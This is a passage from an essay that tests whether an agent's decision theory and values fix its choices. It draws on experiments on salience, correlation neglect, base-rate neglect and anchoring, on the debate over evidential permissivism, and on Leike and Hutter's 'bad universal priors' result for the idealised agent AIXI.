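Because the agent compares payoffs within each state, which payoffs occur together should affect its choice, even when the probabilities of each option's payoffs stay the same. Under expected utility theory, which payoffs occur together makes no difference.

Bordalo and colleagues tested the prediction on a problem that Maurice Allais devised in 1953. The riskier option pays 2,500 with probability 0.33, nothing with probability 0.01, and some amount z with probability 0.66. The safer one pays 2,400 with probability 0.34 and z with probability 0.66. By the independence axiom, z shouldn't affect the choice, but most people choose the safer option when z is 2,400 and the riskier one when z is 0. Salience theory produces this switch for any δ below 0.73. When z is 2,400, the safer option pays 2,400 for certain, and the riskier option's small chance of paying nothing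 stands out. When z is 0, both options may pay nothing, and the 2,500 stands out. Bordalo and colleagues then showed people a table in which both options paid z in the same state. That state should have no effect on the comparison, and about 80 per cent of people made the same choice for both values of z.

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2020), in *Salience and Skewness Preferences*, used pairs of lotteries with the same average and the same variance. In one pair, L paid 135 with probability 0.64 and 60 otherwise, and R paid 81 with probability 0.64 and 156 otherwise. In the first version, R paid 156 exactly when L paid 60, so the state in which R was far ahead stood out. In the second, R's 156 always came with L's 135, and the widest gap was in L's favour. Salience theory predicts that an agent with δ = 0.7 will choose R in the first version and L in the second. Among 192 participants, including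 113 in a preregistered replication, choices of lotteries like R were about 13 percentage points more common in the first version. For more lopsided pairs, where the theory predicts little or no switching, the shift was close to zero.

But when these experiments moved the payoffs, they also changed the number of columns in the table that participants saw. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, suspected that people give more weight to a payoff that appears in two columns than to one that appears in a single column with the same total probability. They ran both problems with 296 students in Beijing. One group saw tables that changed as in the earlier studies, and the other saw tables with a fixed number of columns and fixed column probabilities.

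With the table fixed, moving the payoffs in Allais's problem changed how common the Allais pattern was by about −1 percentage point on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The changes for the three sets of payoffs were +11, −1 and −14 points. Splitting the columns made the pattern 34 points more common. This is a direct problem for salience theory, because splitting a state into two columns changes nothing in Bordalo and colleagues' formula.

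The results for the lottery pairs were less clear. Loewenfeld and Zheng could not reproduce Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's original effect even with the changing tables, and found a shift in the opposite direction. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster reproduced it in a further study, as did Christoph Ostermair. None of these three follow-up studies found the predicted effect when the table stayed fixed. People do seem to weight payoffs by something other than probability, but the evidence that they weight them by contrast within a state now looks weak.

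### Where salience belongs

A defender of the wide claim can count the salience weights as part of the decision theory. The formula ranks options, so it qualifies as a decision theory, with δ and θ as part of the rule. The agents with δ at 0.7 and 0.8 then have different decision theories, so their opposite choices are no objection to the claim. But this makes it harder for two agents to share a theory. Even θ has to be similar for both, because if it were 20 in the example, winning would be the salient state and the agent with δ at 0.7 would take the gamble.

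Whether the weights belong in the rule or in the values is also debatable. *Regret theory* explains similar choices by putting the effect into the utilities: it supposes that people dislike finding out that the other option would have paid more. Loewenfeld and Zheng cite a proof by Fabian Herweg and Daniel Müller that, for choices between two options, the original regret theory is a special case of salience theory. Salience theory is in turn a special case of a more general regret theory. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster accept that choices alone can't separate the two explanations in their experiments. But they doubt that regret affected choices between a lottery and a sure amount, because nobody played out the lottery for people who took the sure amount, so those people never learned whether it would have paid more. The mechanism reading requires this kind of evidence beyond the choices themselves,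 but the summary reading does not.

Salience weighting has little appeal as an ideal. Bordalo and colleagues consider two bets on the same die. For faces one to six, the first pays 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the second pays 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1. Both bets give the same chance of each payoff, but the formula would rank the first higher because the large difference on face six, where it pays 6 and the second pays 1, stands out. To avoid this, they assume that the agent spots such duplicates and discards one before weighing anything. So even in their model, the agent's choice depends partly on a step that comes before the ranking rule.

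Unnoticed facts are much harder to write into the theory. The tags raised the weight the shopper gave to the sales tax, so writing a fixed weight of 0.35 into the shopper's rule wouldn't account for their effect. Nor would a rule that takes in only probabilities and utilities, since the tags changed neither. Salience theory doesn't solve this problem, because Bordalo and colleagues take the consideration set as given and leave out details of presentation such as font colour, though they think these may matter. A rule that covered the tags would have to take in the whole scene and work out what the agent notices. Such a rule would be most of a decision procedure, and if "decision theory" is read that broadly, the claim that an agent's decision theory and values fix its decisions becomes trivial.

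The defender might do better to appeal to credences. Perhaps a shopper who isn't thinking about tax believes, for the moment, that a 5-dollar deodorant costs 5 dollars. Some evidence for this doesn't depend on purchases. Chetty and colleagues showed students a photograph of products and asked for the total due at the register for two of them. Only 18 per cent came within 25 cents of the total with tax when the photograph showed ordinary tags, compared with 75 per cent when it showed the new tags. The wide claim still holds if "credences" means whatever the agent has in mind at the shelf. But these can differ from the credences the same person would report at the door, with no new evidence in between, so the claim depends on attention to supply one of its inputs.

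Counting the tags as part of the situation doesn't help much either. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones build their analysis around how underreaction to taxes differs between people and between tax rates. Two shoppers at the same untagged shelf may have the same tastes and know the same tax, while only one of them remembers to add it.

A different approach derives salience from other facts about the agent. In *Modeling information acquisition* (2025), the agent gathers information before it chooses, and its choices are partly random. Earlier models of this kind assumed a salience weight for each action. Here the weight follows from the best way to acquire information, and an action gets zero weight if another is better whatever happens. The cost of information then replaces salience as the separate ingredient, which the wide claim still doesn't include. The model also doesn't fit attention that a bright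 label captures. In *Salience* (2021), Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer describe such attention as "bottom up", meaning that contrast, surprise or prominence attracts it, and say that it can distract people from their goals.

### Whether the weights are stable

Salience weights could reasonably count as part of an agent's theory if they stayed much the same from one choice to the next. *Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model* (Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey, 2024) offers some evidence that they do. In its experiment, choices about gambling over several steps fit the predictions of salience theory and correlated strongly with one-off choices, which suggests a lasting trait. But even with a strong correlation, each person's δ could still vary enough to change particular decisions.

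Bordalo and colleagues offer 0.7 only as a useful reference value for δ, which they interpret as a proxy for mental load, intelligence, or the ability to attend to several things. Mental load can change within minutes. In the example, the gamble beats the sure 20 only if δ is above 0.75. Suppose an agent has a δ of 0.8 in a quiet room and 0.7 in a noisy one. It takes the gamble in the quiet room and the sure 20 in the noisy one, with the same credences and utilities in both. If the noise counts as changing its decision theory, then knowing the agent's theory in one room isn't enough to predict its choice in the other.

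## Turning evidence into probabilities

The buyers of bridge tickets already had their credences, but a real buyer must work them out from reports from the building site. The standard method is *conditionalization*. The agent starts from a prior, meaning its credences before a given piece of evidence arrives. It then drops every possibility that the evidence rules out and scales up its credences in the rest until they add up to one again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the essence of the method as preserving ratios. If one surviving possibility was twice as likely as another before the evidence, it still is afterwards.

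For a yes-or-no question, the arithmetic is easiest in odds. A credence of one quarter is the same as odds of 1 to 3, and the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. The fraction, called the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose three agents are offered the same ticket as before, which costs 40 and may pay 100. All three start with odds of 1 to 3 that the bridge will open on time. An inspector then publishes a favourable report, which is three times as likely if the bridge will open on time as if it will not. The next day a newspaper copies the report.

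| What the agent does | Odds | Credence | Expected gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores both reports | 1 to 3 | 0.25 | −15 |
| Counts the inspector's report once | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Counts the newspaper as a second source | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 35 |

Once the agent has the original report, the copy's likelihood ratio is 1, because the newspaper would have printed the inspector's findings whether or not they were right. The agent that ignores both reports refuses the ticket, and the other two buy it. If the price rose to 60, the careful agent would refuse because it would expect to lose 10, while the double counter would still buy because it would expect to gain 15.

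All three have the same decision theory, values, prior and reports. If the wide claim is about the credences an agent has when it chooses, this case doesn't refute it, because by then the three disagree about the bridge. If the claim is about the credences they started with, plus the evidence, it is false.

A defender can object that the double counter must have started with a different opinion about newspapers. A prior includes beliefs about how reports come about as well as about whether bridges open on time, and someone who thinks the paper sent its own reporter is right to count the story again. This explains some cases, but not that of a person who knows the story is a copy and counts it twice anyway.

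### Counting one source twice

Such people are common. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann paid students in Bonn to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was correct on average. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. Everyone knew where the numbers came from and had to answer questions before starting, including some that required working out such averages.

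In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the group shown averages saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Doubling each average and subtracting computer A's estimate of 12 recovers the missing estimates, and the mean of all four is 7.75. Anyone who averages the numbers on the screen counts computer A too heavily and gets 9.88. The median answer was 8 among people who saw the separate estimates and 9.1 among those who saw the averages. Answers differed significantly between the groups in nine of the ten tasks, always in the direction expected from double counting.

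Enke and Zimmermann scored each person on a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (no correction). The median score was 0.68 for people shown the averages and 0.05 for people who weren't. When the pay was tripled, people spent longer on the problem, but the median was still 0.65. With only two computers, the median fell to zero. Enke and Zimmermann also ran the four-computer version twice more with small changes in procedure and got medians of 0.39 and 0.24, so it is much more certain that the effect exists than how large it is.

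Most people either corrected fully or hardly corrected at all, a split that the averages hide. Two participants with the same screen and instructions could therefore easily end up with different beliefs. The vast majority gave the right answer when they worked through both versions of the task and so could see how the versions differed, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle.

### Missing evidence and base rates

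People also overlook what a source has left out. In an experiment in Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), a computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. Each participant first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed more numbers, favouring those on the same side as the guess, much as some news sources favour stories that suit their audience. Participants knew this rule, so anyone who had guessed "above" could work out that the hidden numbers were below 100, and therefore 70 on average.

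In one task, people who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers hidden. Counting each hidden number as 70 gives the correct estimate, 110, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median answer among the 74 people who did this task was 120. Another 38 people saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, and their median answer was 110. Over all eight tasks, hiding the numbers moved people's answers about halfway from the correct answer to the average of the visible numbers.

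A note on the screen reminding people of the numbers they couldn't see cut the error by about half. Feedback on six earlier tasks had no measurable effect. Enke concludes that many participants never thought of the hidden numbers, so the error is partly a failure of attention, like that of shoppers who knew about a sales tax but didn't take it into account. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports the same neglect in an investment game where people learned from other investors' results.

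Enke's data give only limited support to the idea that each person has a fixed updating rule, which could be added to their decision theory as a separate component. The usual answers of about 60 per cent of participants matched either the correct method or the plain average, but the typical participant followed their own usual method in only three tasks out of eight.

A third error is to ignore how common something was before the evidence came in. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) told 64 students that 15 of 100 projects were successes and that a test gave the right result 80 per cent of the time. A positive result is then four times as likely for a success as for a failure, so it raises the odds of success from 15:85 to 60:85, a probability of 41 per cent. Of the students, 56 per cent answered 80 per cent after a positive test and 20 per cent after a negative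 one, as if successes and failures had been equally common. Fewer than 5 per cent gave the correct answers.

The students then repeated the task for 200 rounds and saw after each one whether the project had succeeded. Their average answer for a positive test fell from 64 per cent to 54. Another 64 students were not given the figures of 15 and 80 and learned only from the outcomes. Their average ended at 46 per cent, which was closer to the correct answer. The difference could change a decision, because an even-money bet on a project with a positive test looks worth taking only if the estimated chance of success is above 50 per cent.

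Overconfidence explains part of this. When Esponda and colleagues told people after the first round that their answer was wrong, and changed nothing else, their average answer after 200 rounds was 43 per cent. In another version, people could stop the feedback whenever they liked and lock in their answers for the remaining rounds. Only half of those who had the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94 per cent of those who didn't have them.

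These findings don't challenge the model as an ideal, because everyone involved agrees that they show people making mistakes. They do matter for the model as a description of a mechanism, and the defender's usual reply, redescribing the outcomes, is little help here. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz argues that expected utility theory can accommodate people who care about risk, fairness or regret by including those concerns in their utilities. He finds neglect of base rates and of biased sources harder to accommodate. A participant who answers 80 per cent in a task that pays for accuracy doesn't seem to want anything unusual.

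### Values that affect what the agent accepts

In the usual picture, evidence changes an agent's credences, and values come in only when the agent weighs the outcomes. *Human decision processes are not well factored*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that people don't work this way. Its main example is a conversation in which the writer describes an idea for a software tool and a colleague asks whether there are better ways to do the job. The writer finds the questions hard to take in because claims about what would be useful were mixed up with liking the idea for being the writer's own. The essay concludes that values, beliefs and decision theory are entangled, and that people can separate them only with effort and for one question at a time.

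Suppose the engineer who designed the bridge is deciding whether to buy a ticket that pays if it opens on time. She also wants it to open on time for its own sake, but buying the ticket won't speed up the work. Her wish therefore adds the same amount to the value of buying and the value of refusing, and should cancel out. She starts at even odds that the bridge will be on time, then reads a report that is three times as likely if it will be late. If she gives the report its full weight, her odds fall to 1 to 3 and she refuses the ticket. If she dismisses it because it is unwelcome, she stays at even odds and buys. Her wish has then changed her choice, although it made no difference to the comparison of outcomes.

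The wide claim still holds for the engineer at the moment of choice, but her credences and values can't vary separately. To test the effect of her values alone, we would have to change what she cares about while keeping her credences fixed. If she stopped caring about the bridge, though, she would also start believing the report, so either change could explain a different choice.

Some refusals to update are reasonable distrust rather than a leak of this kind. A commenter on the essay points out that people get most of their beliefs about distant matters from other people, and that taking an adversary's word is a serious vulnerability. If a rival firm would predict delays whatever happened, its reports have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the engineer is right to ignore them. One way to tell distrust from wishful thinking is to check whether she is just as suspicious of the firm when the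 bridge is someone else's.

The essay has no data, and its example also fits a milder view, that people have separate beliefs and values but their values sometimes interfere with their beliefs. The essay fairly objects that this milder view needs a new correction for every new bias. But the idea that beliefs and values are "entangled" is not yet a rival theory, because it doesn't predict which reports a person will reject or to what degree. Enke and Zimmermann's single number between 0 and 1 at least gives the direction of the error.

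### Whether evidence permits only one credence

An ideal agent would make none of these mistakes, but it would still need a prior, since conditionalization only revises credences that already exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, and wonders about the next one. Suppose an agent began by thinking "a hundred black, then a white one" twice as likely as "a hundred and one black". Both possibilities fit everything the agent has seen, so conditionalization preserves the ratio. The agent now thinks the next raven is twice as likely to be white as black, even though it has updated perfectly.

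*Subjective* Bayesians accept any coherent prior, so they would have to accept this one. *Objective* Bayesians add further requirements, usually some version of splitting probability evenly between the possibilities. They then face the same problem the ticket buyers had in deciding how to list those possibilities.

This reflects a more general dispute over whether a body of evidence always makes exactly one state of belief rational. Supporters of *uniqueness* say it does, while *permissivists* say that some bodies of evidence allow more than one. If uniqueness is true, the narrow claim can be defended against the bridge example in the way described earlier, at least for ideal agents.

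Jackson and LaFore's *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence* surveys the arguments. One argument for uniqueness, from Roger White, is that beliefs would otherwise be arbitrary. If a juror's evidence permits both "guilty" and "not guilty", then something with no bearing on the truth must determine which one the juror believes. Worse, the juror could apparently switch between the two verdicts at will, with no new evidence.

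Greco and Hedden (2016), in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, start from two uses of the word "rational". People use it to decide whose opinions to adopt and to plan what to believe in situations they may meet. Uniqueness suits both uses. If a rational colleague with all of my evidence and more is 70 per cent sure of something, I have good reason to be 70 per cent sure too. If the evidence also permitted 40 per cent, it would be less clear why I should adopt my colleague's figure.

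Permissivists reply that evidence supports a conclusion only relative to standards for interpreting it, such as how much weight to give simple explanations, or how to balance believing truths against avoiding errors. A juror who is anxious to avoid errors may suspend judgment where a bolder one convicts. Neither chooses arbitrarily, because each follows standards that concern the truth, and neither can switch conclusions at will while keeping the same standards. In *Plausible Permissivism*, Titelbaum and Kopec argue that each of the main arguments for uniqueness either rests on a misunderstanding of permissivism or is circular.

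Jackson and LaFore add an example from palaeontology. Stegosaurus had large plates and spikes along its back, and specialists working from the same fossils disagree about whether these regulated heat, deterred attackers or helped the animals recognise each other. Nobody thinks that only one camp can be rational. I would put more weight on this example than on the jurors, though a supporter of uniqueness can reply that the rational response to such fossils is to spread one's credence over all three theories. *A new argument for uniqueness about evidential support* adds the objection that permissivists have looked for single counterexamples and have not explained which cases are permissive and why.

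Jackson and LaFore also distinguish two versions of permissivism. On the weaker version, evidence alone sometimes fails to determine what to believe, but evidence together with the agent's standards may always do so. On the stronger version, even the agent's whole situation can fail to determine it. The weaker version is enough to damage the narrow claim, because it makes the agent's standards an additional factor.

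The standards need not be values, although caring more about avoiding errors than about finding truths does sound like one. The ticket buyers care only about money, and two such people can still read a thin file of evidence differently, so their standards are not among the things they want for their own sake. *A Defense of Impurist Permissivism* (Wu 2023) connects this debate to a related one about whether factors unrelated to truth can bear on what it is rational to believe. If they can, the engineer's mistake was how she let her pride affect her credence, not simply that she let something other than evidence affect it.

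### Choosing beliefs by their results

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that we can't skip the philosophy and just adopt whichever way of forming beliefs works best. They consider four things that "works best" might mean.

Assigning probabilities rationally might mean never accepting a sure loss. Suppose someone's credence is 0.75 that the bridge will be on time and 0.30 that it will be late. They should be willing to pay 75 for a ticket that pays 100 if it is on time, and 30 for a ticket that pays 100 if it is late. Together the tickets cost 105 and always pay 100. Avoiding sure losses rules out these credences, but it allows both 0.5 with 0.5 and 0.3 with 0.7, which lead to opposite choices about the original ticket.

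It might mean doing well in the long run. Many learning methods provably approach the best possible outcome if the agent can keep trying and seeing the results. Those guarantees don't help with a decision that the agent makes only once, whose results it never sees, or whose mistakes can't be undone.

Or it might mean having worked so far, but a good record is a reason for trust only if whatever produced it is still operating. A person's gut feeling may be good at judging character but useless at picking shares. The belief that the new case resembles the old ones needs its own support, which a record of past success can't provide without circular reasoning.

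The last candidate test for a way of forming beliefs is whether it gives advice that already seems right. DiGiovanni and Clifton reply that anyone who judges actions by their consequences shouldn't reject a way of forming beliefs merely because its recommendations are unwelcome. So the choice has to draw on something other than results, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses or an even split of probability where nothing favours either side. Where such principles don't settle the question, DiGiovanni and Clifton favour suspending judgment.

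The argument is strongest for rare and irreversible decisions. When the same situation recurs many times, people can estimate probabilities mostly from results, as did the students who knew nothing about the projects and came within five points of the right answer after 200 rounds. Even they had to assume that later projects would be like earlier ones, but most people would grant that. The ticket buyers would probably not keep their probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 after seeing the results of two hundred bridges.

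### A perfect updater with a bad prior

One striking result about priors concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It maximises its expected total reward, giving later rewards less weight. It considers every computable environment it might be in and updates its credences over them by conditionalization, so no computer could run it.

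Its prior is *universal*, meaning that it gives each of those environments positive credence. Usually an environment gets more if a shorter program can generate it. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, or strictly on the choice of a *universal Turing machine*, an abstract computer that can run any program. For pure prediction the choice hardly matters, since switching machines changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. This guarantee does not extend to actions.

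*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to build a prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do after each possible history.

1. Pick any computable policy, for example "always press the left button". Pick an ordinary universal prior and a small threshold, say 0.1.
2. Describe a trap environment. As long as the agent obeys the policy, the trap produces exactly the observations and rewards that the ordinary prior would lead it to expect. After the first disobedient action, the reward is 0 for ever.
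3. Mix the two, with weight 0.5 on the trap and 0.05 on the ordinary prior. The result is still universal, because every environment keeps some of its credence. The trap is now ten times as likely as the ordinary alternative.
4. Let the agent obey for a while. The trap and the alternative predict the same things for an obedient agent, so nothing it sees can favour either, and the ratio stays at ten to one.
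5. Compare the options. Obeying is worth whatever the ordinary prior expects from the policy, perhaps 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Disobeying is worth nothing if the trap is real, and at most 1 if it isn't, which comes to at most 1/11, or about 0.09.

So the agent obeys whenever it expects the policy to yield more than 0.1. It never tests the threat and therefore keeps believing in it, just as the raven watcher kept believing in a white raven after seeing a hundred black ones. Leike and Hutter call a prior like this a *dogmatic prior*. Whoever designs the prior can lower the threshold to make the agent obey for any chosen number of steps, whatever it observes along the way. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for any policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one.

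If AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third digit right. That policy earns an average of 1/3, which is worse than guessing. Leike's later thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), includes a prior that stops a computable relative of AIXI from acting at all.

Two AIXIs with different priors can thus have the same decision theory, utility function and observations, update without error, and still differ in almost any way in how they behave. This is consistent with the wide claim, since their credences differ. But the decision theory and values rule out very little, so the agents' behavior depends almost entirely on their credences.

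The obvious objection is that such priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them should count as unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural machine. One plausible test is whether the odd machine and an ordinary one can each imitate the other with a short program. A machine with a simple dogma can pass this test. With a threshold of 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs at most four extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The number of extra bits the ordinary machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one grows with the complexity of the policy, so it is small for a policy as simple as "do nothing". The test also needs a reference machine to measure from, which brings back the original problem of choosing a machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily they simulate each other, but found that the distribution he was looking for doesn't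 exist.

Performance cannot pick out the right prior either. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built with one universal prior can score close to the minimum when the weights come from another, and that any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of weights. These results are an unusually clear case of DiGiovanni and Clifton's point.

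Some agents avoid this problem. One that cares only about the next reward can't be deterred by a threat of later punishment, and AIXI learns to predict sequences if its horizon is a single step. How far ahead an agent cares is arguably one of its values, so here the values limit the prior's effect. A far-sighted agent is also safe if it knows that its world belongs to a class where it can always return to an earlier state, so that no mistake is permanent. In such a world, a Bayesian agent's results approach the best possible if its horizon keeps growing. Even a dogmatic AIXI learns the true value of the policy it is following, though it never learns the value of the alternatives.

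The usual way to reduce the prior's influence is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its credences and acts for a time as if that one were real. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds bursts of exploration, and its average performance approaches the optimum whichever universal prior it starts with. But Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and that an agent can meet this standard of success by entering a trap where its actions no longer matter. These agents also don't choose the option with the highest expected utility at every step, so exploration reduces the prior's influence by changing the decision theory.

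## Turning values into utilities

The ticket buyers cared only about money, so each unit of money could count as one unit of utility. Someone who cares about both pay and free time has to combine the two into a single number for each outcome before expected utility theory can rank their options. The theory takes that number as an input and has no method for producing it.

### Two jobs

Suppose a person says that pay and free time matter equally. Job X pays 80 thousand a year and leaves 20 free hours a week. Job Y pays 60 thousand and leaves 35 free hours. The person knows exactly what each job offers, so credences and supposition rules make no difference to the choice.

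Thousands and hours are different units, so the person needs a common scale. One natural method scores each feature by its place in the range on offer, with 0 for the lowest, 1 for the highest and the rest in proportion, and then averages the two scores. With only X and Y on offer, X scores 1 for pay and 0 for time, Y scores 0 and 1, and the jobs tie. A third offer breaks the tie:

| Jobs on offer | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of third job |
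|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| X, Y and (20, 30) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| X, Y and (70, 0) | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The person would never take either of the extra jobs, because the one at (20, 30) is worse than Y in both respects and the one at (70, 0) is worse than X in both. Yet adding the job at (20, 30) makes Y win, and adding the one at (70, 0) instead makes X win.

This happens because the method treats the whole range of pay as worth the same as the whole range of time. Each weekly hour therefore counts for 4 thousand when pay varies by 60 thousand and time by 15 hours, but only about 0.57 thousand when pay varies by 20 thousand and time by 35 hours. Moving from X to Y costs 20 thousand and gains 15 hours, so it is worthwhile only if an hour is worth more than 1.33 thousand. With just two jobs on offer, the method always sets the rate at the break-even point, so even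 (80, 20) and (79, 60) would tie.

Fixing the scale in advance removes the reversal. If pay runs from 0 to 100 and time from 0 to 50, X scores 0.60 and Y scores 0.65, and adding a third job can't change that. But if time runs from 0 to 100, X scores 0.50 and Y scores 0.475, so X wins. An hour is worth 2 thousand in pay on the first scale and 1 thousand on the second, and "pay and free time matter equally" is compatible with both.

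The person may have more definite values than that sentence conveys. They might say at once that they would give up 20 thousand for 15 hours a week, which would rule out the second scale. If they have no answer ready, two people could care about the same things, in the same words and with the same conviction, and still take different jobs. The wide claim then fails if "values" means what an agent cares about. It holds if "values" means the agent's utility function, but something has to produce that function, and someone who rescales for every new set of offers doesn't have a single utility function over jobs.

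An extra option can reasonably affect a choice between two others. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, describe an experiment by John List in which each participant had 10 dollars and a stranger had 5. When participants could give the stranger up to 5 dollars, about 70 per cent gave something, and many gave 2.50. When List also let them take a dollar from the stranger, the peak at 2.50 disappeared and giving nothing became the most common choice, although only 20 per cent took the dollar.

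Giving nothing is the meanest act available in the first version but not in the second. A person with a steady wish not to be mean could therefore give in the first and keep everything in the second, and a utility function over suitably described outcomes could represent both choices. This defence doesn't help the job seeker much, because turning down a job at (20, 30) doesn't change what it is like to work at X or Y, though the offer might reveal something about the job market.

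### When choices and prices disagree

If people had a settled utility for each option, different ways of measuring it should give the same ranking. The classic counterexample is Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding that people often choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. Utilities inferred from these people's choices therefore rank the gambles in the opposite order from utilities inferred from their prices.

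Salience theory offers one explanation of this *preference reversal*. Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves proposed that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds, whereas people who choose between the gambles pay more attention to the odds. On both explanations, whether people are asked to price or to choose affects how they combine prize and probability. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect in 1979, for instance by playing the gambles for real money, but it persisted.

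Reversals also occur without gambling. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, recount a study of two imaginary political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a drunk-driving conviction. People who judged the candidates separately rated the first higher, while people who saw both preferred the second. Christopher Hsee and colleagues explain that such cases arise because some features are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 1,000 is a lot of jobs for a politician to bring, but everyone can see that 5,000 is more. A voter who sees only one candidate has no scale for jobs, much as the job seeker had none for hours.

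### Arbitrary starting points

Ariely and colleagues then tested whether an irrelevant number could supply the missing scale. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

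Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered 56 dollars on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered 16 dollars. Across the six products, students with above-median numbers offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the rest. The students had only a loose idea of what the products were worth, but nearly all of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one.

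Ariely and colleagues call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness." In their explanation, someone might find any price from $5 to $30 acceptable for an ordinary wine, and any price from $10 to $50 for a rare one. An offer of the ordinary wine at $25 falls within the first range, so the person's values don't determine the answer. If the person happens to say yes, that answer becomes a precedent, and they must now value the rare wine at more than $25. Later answers are coherent because the person keeps each one consistent with the earlier ones.

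This weakens the link between representation theorems and values. A person who remembers every earlier choice and respects transitivity will choose consistently with it, even if the first choice was accidental. If the later choices also satisfy the other axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees a utility function that reproduces them, though part of that function may come from an identification number rather than from the person's values.

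The prices people gave for keyboards could reflect guesses about shop prices, so the second experiment used something with no market price. 132 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others considered whether they would for 50 cents, and the rest got no such question. Over nine rounds, everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds.

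After each answer, a computer drew a price at random. If the draw was higher than the stated price, the participant heard the noise and received the drawn amount. Otherwise nothing happened. The stated price affected whether the deal went through but not how much it paid, so participants did best by answering honestly. People who had considered 10 cents asked for 39.82 cents on average, people who had considered 50 cents asked for 59.60, and people with no starting figure asked for 43.87.

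Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn’t Make a Summer*, repeated this experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The average price was 19.60 cents after the low figure, 25.20 after the high one and 22.76 with neither. Prices were about 29 per cent higher after the high figure than after the low one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.253). In the original experiment, the difference was 50 per cent. These averages count every price above 100 cents as 101, following the original method. Without that step, the averages were almost identical, at 27.92 cents after the low figure and 27.81 after the high one.

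That doesn't show that the original effect was false. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, note that nearly half the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low figure to lower them. They conclude that the replication was too imprecise to distinguish a sizable effect from none. Maniadis and colleagues also warn against concluding much from one small experiment.

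Larger reviews suggest that the effect is real but that the keyboard figures are unusually large. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results and finds a large average effect across many kinds of numerical judgment. Evidence on prices matters more here, and *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes earlier results on them as inconsistent. *Anchoring in economics* (Maniadis) summarises a meta-analysis of 53 studies that found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies. Real financial incentives made no clear difference. The effect was larger when the starting figure was not random, which suggests that some participants sensibly treated it as a hint about the price.

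Even a moderate effect can change a decision. Suppose two people would each accept anything from 40 to 60 cents for hearing the noise, but an irrelevant question leads one to settle on 45 cents and the other on 55. The first will then accept an offer of 50 cents, and the second will refuse it.

### Adapting to recent payoffs

In the job example, a wider range of pay made each thousand count for less. Frydman and Jin (2020), in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, looked for a similar effect in risky choices. They start from *efficient coding*, the idea that the brain has limited capacity for telling amounts apart and devotes most of it to the amounts it meets most often. Someone who has recently seen payoffs between 16 and 24 dollars should easily tell 20 from 21. After payoffs between 8 and 32, the same capacity has to cover three times the range, so the difference should be harder to perceive.

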